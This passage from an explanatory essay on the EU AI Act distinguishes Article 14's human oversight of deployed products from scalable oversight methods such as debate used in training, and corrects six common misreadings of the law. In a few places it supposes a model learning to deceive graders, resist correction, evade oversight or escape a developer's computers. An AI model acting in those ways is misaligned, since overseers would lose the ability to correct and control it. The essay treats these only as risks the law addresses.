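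Section 2 of Annex XI covers models with systemic risk, a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ basic calculations. Where applicable, their providers must describe in detail "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". Alignment would naturally include training a model on feedback so that it behaves as intended. The annex requires providers to describe such training if they did it, but does not require them to do it.

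Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, as well as from its release or use. Recital 110's examples of these risks include unintended problems of control relating to "alignment with human intent". In July 2026, the Commission also included loss of human control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

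These provisions are a better basis than Article 14 for arguing that providers must supervise training well. If graders reward a model for fooling them, it may learn to deceive people or resist correction, and on a large enough scale this could be a systemic risk. Article 55 would then require the provider to act. But the provider could monitor the model, limit who can use it or keep it off the market instead of improving the graders' verdicts.

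An authority could require better verdicts only if no other measure reduced the risk enough, which would not be easy to show from the evidence. Debate kept training stable in Google DeepMind's experiment, but nobody has shown that it prevents a loss of control.

### Three kinds of rule

The table separates duties to describe training, duties to train in a certain way, and duties to reduce a risk. People can easily mistake the first for the second.

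| Kind of rule | What the provider has to do | Where the Act contains it |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a method | Write down how it trained the model, whatever method it used | Article 53, with Annex XI; Annex IV for high-risk systems |
| Mitigating a risk | Reduce a possible harm by suitable means of its own choice | Articles 9 and 55; Article 15 on feedback loops |
| Prescribing a method | Use a particular way of judging answers in training, such as debate | Nowhere |

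Article 10 sets a quality standard for training data, but it lets the provider decide who labels the data and what help the labelers get.

A documentation duty can influence training indirectly, because a company that has to explain its design choices to an authority may be reluctant to write that its graders could not understand the answers they scored. But if the company did write this, its documentation could still be complete, and the authority would need another provision, such as Article 55, to require a change.

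### What the Code of Practice adds

Providers of general-purpose models can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with Chapter V. The Code's safety and security chapter, written by independent experts appointed by the Commission, covers only models with systemic risk. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, signatories must adopt appropriate safety mitigations. Its examples include filtering training data, monitoring outputs and changing the model's behaviour, "such as fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests". The chapter treats misalignment with human intent as a possible source of risk and requires every signatory to consider loss of control, but it does not name debate, iterated amplification, weak-to-strong training or any other scalable oversight method. Signing is voluntary, and providers may demonstrate compliance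 in other ways (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

### Who can read the documentation

Outsiders will usually not see how a company supervised its training. Under Article 53, the provider must give the technical documentation, on request, to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. These bodies must protect trade secrets. The provider must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, but that summary does not cover how graders scored the model's answers.

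Companies that build products on the model receive the information listed in Annex XII, such as the model's intended tasks, its licence and the type and origin of its training data. Annex XII does not include the training methods or design choices that Annex XI requires. The maker of the CV tool might therefore learn what kinds of text its supplier used, but not how the supplier's graders judged answers about job applicants, unless the supplier agrees to disclose more.

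National authorities can obtain the Annex IV documentation for a high-risk system by making a reasoned request. An independent assessor also examines it where the law requires an outside assessment. The Act gives rejected applicants no general right to read the documentation.

Signatories of the Code must also give the AI Office a report on each model, normally without redactions, by the time they release it. The office can accept a short interim report by then and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. The report describes the training method and how the company uses the model, including its use in the "development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". It also outlines the techniques the company plans to use to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models.

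A signatory that used one released model to judge another's answers in training would therefore have to tell the AI Office. The public might not find out, because signatories publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. So even if researchers have no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight in production, the AI Office could know of one.

### What the AI Office can do

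The duties for general-purpose models had no EU enforcement behind them for their first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them through the AI Office:

- Under Article 91, it can demand a provider's documentation and further information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself, for example if the documents are not enough to show whether the provider complies.
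- Under Article 93, it can request that a provider comply with its duties, mitigate a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Under Article 101, it can impose fines.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The high-risk rules have the same maximum.

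The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents.

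These powers could make one company's training method legally binding. Before requesting measures under Article 93, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers specific measures to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding. A company could in principle promise to have a critic check its graders' work, and the Commission could then hold it to that promise. The obligation would come from the company's own offer and would not apply to its competitors.

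The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many AI systems developed by the same provider as their underlying general-purpose model. If a company builds a recruitment agent on its own model, the office will in most cases supervise both. Once the high-risk rules apply, it could investigate how recruiters stop the agent and ask how the company trained the model, but the first concerns the company's duties under Article 14 and the second its separate duties under Article 53.

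### Does the Act apply before release?

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a company places the system or model on the market or puts it into service, and most supervised training happens before then. Other EU laws, such as the GDPR, still apply. As *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out, the exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so a provider cannot rely on it to try out an unfinished CV-screening tool on real applicants.

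Under Recital 25, the exclusion does not remove the duty to comply once a system reaches the market. The high-risk rules then also cover work done before launch. If the provider of the CV tool labels its data in 2026 and launches the tool in January 2028, it will have to show that those labels meet Article 10. It will not have to do so if it abandons the tool before release.

Models with systemic risk are harder to fit into this scheme, because some of their providers' duties seem to begin earlier. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and the provider can learn this before training ends. Article 55 covers risks that stem from development. Signatories of the Code recognise that they should take measures across the "entire model lifecycle", including before release, and commit to continuing development only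 if they judge the systemic risks acceptable.

One way to reconcile these provisions is to treat Article 55 like the high-risk rules. The provider would be responsible for risks from development once it released the model, and could organise the training as it liked until then. This respects the broad wording of Article 2(8), but it would make the duty useless against harm during training, such as a model escaping from the developer's computers. Alternatively, Article 55 may already apply during the training of a model that its provider intends to release. This gives more effect to the word "development", but narrows the exclusion. The Code cannot settle the question, because a voluntary code cannot extend the law.

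Pistillo distinguishes three stages of development: experimentation and planning, pretraining, and later training such as reinforcement learning. Pistillo considers it unclear whether Article 2(8) exempts all three or only some. Scalable oversight is used mainly in later training. Article 2(6) separately exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. In Pistillo's view, this could include a model that researchers train to exhibit a fault so that they can study it, but not work on a reinforcement learning process that fixes weaknesses in existing products. A company that used debate to improve its next commercial model would therefore probably have to rely on Article 2(8), and could do so only until the model's release.

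A company may also use a model internally long before selling it, perhaps as a critic that helps train other models. Pistillo argues that internal use can count as putting a system into service, which would end the exclusion for that system, but calls the wider question open. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a general-purpose model as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes essential to providing a product or service to others. A critic might meet that test if the company could not train its commercial models without it. The company would then have to document the critic and, if it posed systemic risk, mitigate that risk. Chapter V would still set no minimum accuracy for the critic's verdicts.

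## What false claims about the law follow from confusing the two?

Someone who confuses human oversight with scalable oversight may conclude that the EU has already dealt with a problem it has not addressed, or that Article 14 has failed to do something it was not meant to do. Six such claims are especially tempting, of which three overstate the law and three dismiss it. Published writers come close to making two of them, one about alignment and one about the limits of human judgement. The other four are inferences a reader could easily draw, not anyone's stated view.

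The confusion is understandable, because people who work on AI risk don't share a vocabulary. *Musings from a Lawyer turned AI Safety researcher*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an AI governance conference where two speakers had very different ideas of risk. The AI safety speaker thought existing regulation did not yet address the most dangerous risks, while the compliance professional thought a company dealt with risk by identifying the use case and classifying it correctly.

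Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use the words differently again. They define control as what people do beforehand or in real time to prevent failures, and oversight mainly as review afterwards or governance. By these definitions, the recruiter's stop button and training a model on human feedback are both forms of control. The word "oversight" alone is therefore a poor guide to which activity a writer means.

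### "The EU already requires scalable oversight"

Someone might argue that the Act requires scalable oversight because Article 14 requires effective oversight, nobody can effectively oversee a system whose outputs they cannot judge, and scalable oversight is how people supervise such systems.

The first two sentences are about a person watching a product in use, but the third switches to a judge whose verdict trains a model. If recruiters could not judge a CV tool's rankings, the provider could give them better explanations, limit what the tool does or stop selling it for recruitment, all without changing how anyone scored the model's answers. The Act requires that people can oversee high-risk systems in use, and lets providers choose how to supervise training.

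The nearest published statement is much more careful. In *Katalina Hernandez's quick takes*, Hernandez offers to write a guide to the Act for alignment researchers, with notes on how tools such as scalable oversight "might interface with conformity assessments". For example, a provider could describe debate training in its technical documentation and cite it as one reason to expect accurate outputs, but it would still have to show that overseers can use the controls.

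The ordinary meaning of "scalable" adds to the confusion. In a June 2026 comment on *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, Remy Wehrung wrote that few organisations would have employees supervise every AI-assisted decision. Wehrung thought the "most scalable approach" would probably use AI agents to monitor systems and record when people could have intervened. Wehrung was discussing products in use, but a reader who knows the research term could think the proposal concerns training.

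*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented use of scalable oversight in production. If the law required it, every frontier lab selling in the EU would apparently be either breaking the law or complying without disclosing it.

The claim would become true if the EU amended the Act to prescribe a method or to set a minimum accuracy for the verdicts used in training. A European standard could go partway. Nannini and colleagues argue that any standard for Article 14 must deal with agents that learned to evade oversight during training, so a standard might include a requirement for evidence about how providers trained a model. But providers may demonstrate compliance without following the standard, so even that requirement would not create a general duty to use scalable oversight.

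### "Article 14 obliges frontier developers to keep superhuman models supervisable"

One false claim is that the Act requires the developer of a model that outperforms every human expert to ensure that people can supervise it. This claim assumes that the model's capability makes it high-risk AI, for which the Act requires human oversight.

Two terms change meaning in this claim. "High-risk" in the Act depends on a system's intended purpose, not its power. Oversight in Article 14 means that someone can, for example, reject a ranking or stop a product, whereas "supervisable" in the claim means that people can tell the model's good work from its bad work.

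People may be able to control a model without being able to supervise its work in the sense that matters to alignment researchers. For example, a model might design a chemical plant that no engineer can check, but stop work immediately whenever anyone tells it to.

Frontier developers do have duties, but these come from Chapter V. *The EU AI Act*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk would cover all current frontier models. Their developers must assess and mitigate systemic risks such as loss of human control, but they don't have to ensure that people can judge everything the models produce.

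Even careful writers can mix up the two sets of rules. Manheim and Homewood say that the Act's requirements for human oversight are "evidently left for the Code of Practice", and complain that the Code does not define them either. The Code is for general-purpose models, so it would be an odd place to define oversight under Article 14. This mistake does little harm to their argument, because they go on to say, broadly correctly, that standards bodies have to work out what meaningful oversight is.

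The claim can be true of a particular product. If a frontier developer built a recruitment agent on its own model and sold it in the EU, Article 14 would, once it applies, require that people can oversee the agent effectively. The claim would be true of the model itself only if the EU extended Article 14 from high-risk systems to general-purpose models.

### "Alignment is now a legal duty"

Hernandez, a lawyer, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the alignment community had won "a major victory in the regulatory landscape" that many people had missed. The victory was that Recital 110 of the Act mentions "alignment with human intent". Hernandez believed no law or major regulatory text had mentioned alignment before, and concluded that alignment was now part of the EU's regulatory vocabulary.

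That conclusion is correct, and so is the observation that few policymakers know what the term means. Hernandez did not claim that developers now have to align their models, but a reader who sees the word "victory" could easily infer that they do.

The recital's wording does not support this claim. The relevant sentence begins "International approaches have so far identified the need to pay attention to risks" and goes on to mention misuse and problems of control. It describes what others have identified and does not require anything of providers. A recital also cannot create a duty by itself.

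Recital 110 could still affect how authorities interpret Article 55, which requires providers to mitigate systemic risks. If a model pursued goals its developer never intended, the AI Office could cite the recital to argue that this was a systemic risk. The legal duty to mitigate it would then come from Article 55.

In this claim, the confusion starts with "alignment" and then extends to "oversight". In the recital, alignment is something that can go wrong. In Annex XI, it is an adjustment to a model that providers must describe if they made it. In research, it is both a goal and a field that includes scalable oversight. Someone who reads the legal references in the research sense may conclude that developers must achieve alignment and must use scalable oversight to do so. But the duty in Annex XI to describe such adjustments does not require providers to make them.

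*Scaling AI Regulation*, a LessWrong post by someone with a background in law and AI governance, helps correct this confusion. It says the Act introduces "some oversight obligations" but does not require anyone to fund research on alignment, or on safety in general. It adds that most of the developers' duties concern documentation, much of which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI already produce. This describes Article 53 fairly, but the post leaves out the duty to mitigate systemic risks.

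To make alignment a legal duty in its own right, the Act would have to set a standard of behaviour that a model must meet, and someone would need a reliable way to test whether the model meets it. Nobody yet has such a test for work that people cannot judge.

### "Article 14 is pointless, because people cannot judge superhuman outputs"

This claim has better evidence than the others. In July 2026, the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argued that AI can erode the skill people need to oversee it. People keep their expertise through practice, and the AI system now does the work that used to provide it. In one of the paper's examples, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them may gradually lose the ability to notice a strategic omission.

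The article also uses GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, to show how quickly AI has overtaken experts. Human specialists answer about 65% correctly. The strongest version of GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out in late 2023, and by 2026 the leading model scored about 94%. The article concludes that a regulation can "guarantee the possibility of intervention", but not that the person will know when to intervene.

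That is right, but it does not make Article 14 pointless, nor does the article say so. It calls for overseers to demonstrate that they can override a system and to practise regularly without AI, as pilots have to fly without autopilot. Deployers already have a legal reason to arrange such practice, because Article 26(2) requires them to assign competent people to oversight. A bank whose recruiters could no longer assess a CV would therefore have a legal problem as well as a practical one.

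The claim also depends on a change in what "judging outputs" means. Article 14 is about whether people can prevent or reduce harm from a particular product, while the claim is about whether they can verify any answer from a system that is better than they are. An overseer often doesn't need to match the system to prevent harm. A recruiter who could not rank 5,000 applications in an afternoon could still notice that a ranking tool had rejected every applicant from one university.

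Manheim and Homewood are more pessimistic than the World Economic Forum article. They argue that people cannot meaningfully review a language model's changes to complex software in real time, because even the software's own developers often don't understand what a change will affect. They warn that some systems may be impossible to supervise adequately. But they are hopeful about limited, well-understood systems, which could include many of the products Article 14 covers.

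They also propose replacing a general verdict with a measurement. A company would state which risks each method of supervision addresses, what has to be true for it to work, how it could fail and when someone will review it. It could then multiply three rates: the share of failures that an overseer sees, the share of those that the overseer recognises, and the share of those that someone corrects. If recruiters see half of the bad rankings, recognise 60% of those and correct 90% of the ones they recognise, oversight fixes 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 27% of the bad rankings. The bank may consider that far too low, but it would know which rate to improve.

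Article 14 would matter more if nobody could recognise a harmful output from some high-risk system, even with help, because the system would fail the requirement that people can oversee it effectively. The provider could not lawfully sell it for that high-risk use. Article 14 would become pointless only if authorities accepted a training certificate and a stop button as proof of effective oversight, which is a realistic worry. Bauer calls Article 14 a capability standard and argues that a regulator can verify it no better than a client can. Tests with planted errors would help with verification, though they would cost money.

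### "Failed debate experiments show that the law cannot work"

Some experiments have found that debate does not help weaker models judge stronger ones. A critic of the Act might wrongly conclude that if oversight fails in the laboratory, a law that depends on oversight must fail too.

But the experiments and the law use different measures of success. A debate experiment succeeds if a judge picks the right answer more often after reading the arguments, while oversight under Article 14 succeeds if the people overseeing a particular product can prevent or reduce harm. Sterz and colleagues explain that in a legal dispute, courts would have to examine whether the specific design of the oversight measures was effective. A court looking at the bank's CV tool would want to know what the recruiters could see, how much time they had and which bad rankings they caught, and it would learn almost nothing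 from whether one language model could win an argument with another about an exam question.

Some of the experiments found clear benefits, so it is also wrong to say that they simply failed. Even a clearly negative result would show only that one kind of help did not improve a judge's verdicts, not that people do badly on tasks they can judge for themselves. The experiments on automation bias would better support an argument against Article 14.

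The mistake can also favour companies. A provider might cite a successful debate experiment as evidence that its product meets Article 14, but that argument would be no better.

Debate experiments would become directly relevant if a provider built debate into the product, for instance by showing recruiters a critic's objections to each ranking. If recruiters in tests still accepted the bad rankings, this would count against the product's compliance but not against the law, since the law's requirements would have led the provider to discover the problem.

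### "EU law says nothing about training"

People who have just learned to separate the two kinds of oversight are the most likely to conclude, wrongly, that the EU does not regulate training. They infer this from the fact that Article 14 concerns systems in use, while scalable oversight mainly concerns training.

The error is to treat Article 14 as if it were the whole Act. Other provisions cover training data, documentation of training methods and systemic risks from development, though none prescribes how a judge must assess a model's answers.

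A narrower version of the claim is true. A company that trains and uses a model solely for scientific research has few duties under the Act. But a company that plans to sell its model would take a serious risk by relying on the broader version, because it might keep no record of how its graders worked and later have to produce one for the AI Office.

### Who pays for the mistake

False claims about the law can affect whether companies use scalable oversight. Suppose two companies are racing to release similar models, and training with debate would take each of them six extra weeks. If the law required debate, both would release six weeks later and neither would fall behind. Without such a law, if one company chooses to use debate, its rival can skip it and release first.

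Competition can discourage companies from using scalable oversight. Someone who thinks the EU already requires it will therefore misjudge both companies' incentives, and may assume that competition has no such effect. The lack of documented use in production is consistent with competitive pressure, though companies may also doubt that the methods are ready.

The effect on legislation could be more serious. Legislators have no reason to propose a duty they believe already exists, and campaigners who believe alignment is already compulsory may work on something else.

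The argument about competition has limits. If debate improves a model, as it slightly did in Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment, a company may pay for it without being required to. A legal duty puts companies on an equal footing only if it binds all of them and an authority can check who has complied. And a duty to use a method that does not work would add expense without any benefit.

*Will the EU regulations on AI matter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an extreme version, in which companies must demonstrate mathematically that every narrow AI system they release is aligned and robust. According to the post, this burden would probably drive most companies out of the market, though a counterargument is that it would also encourage a great deal of investment in the necessary research. The post argues for a more moderate rule that combines some testing with incentives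 for safety research. A duty to have a critic check training labels would be far lighter than a duty of mathematical proof, so companies would be less likely to leave.

Dismissing the law can also cause harm. A bank that considers Article 14 pointless may not test whether its recruiters notice bad rankings. A legislator who agrees may respond to a problem that mainly concerns much more capable systems by weakening a rule that could protect job applicants well.

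### Five questions for any claim about the law

Vagueness about oversight is common. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models. They found that writers often invoke human oversight without stating who reviews the output, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it. Five questions expose most of the mistakes about what the law requires:

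1. **Which actor?** The duty may fall on the provider of a system, the provider of a general-purpose model or the deployer.
2. **Which system or model?** One company can have duties for both. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company which builds its model into its own product and sells the product will usually count as having put the model on the market too.
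3. **Which stage?** The claim may concern training, release or use.
4. **Which provision?** An article can impose a duty, whereas a recital can only help to interpret one.
5. **Applicable since when?** A rule can be in force for years before anyone has to comply with it.

Even specialists can get the date of application wrong. Chaturvedi and colleagues write that the Act's high-risk obligations "have applied since 2 August 2026", but the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Other parts of the Act did start to apply that day, including transparency duties under Article 50 and the Act's enforcement framework, according to Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act*.

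The claim "Since August 2026, EU law has required frontier developers to keep their models under human oversight" misstates the law. Article 14 covers high-risk systems rather than models, and it binds a frontier developer only if that company also provides such a system. It is also unclear whether "keep under human oversight" refers to training or to use. Article 55 fits the claim better, but it requires developers to mitigate systemic risks and does not mention human oversight. The date is wrong for both articles. Article 14 does not apply yet, and Article 55 has applied since August 2025, with a longer deadline for models already on the market by then. The Commission gained the power to enforce Article 55 in August 2026.

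Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks, including loss of human control. The Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026.
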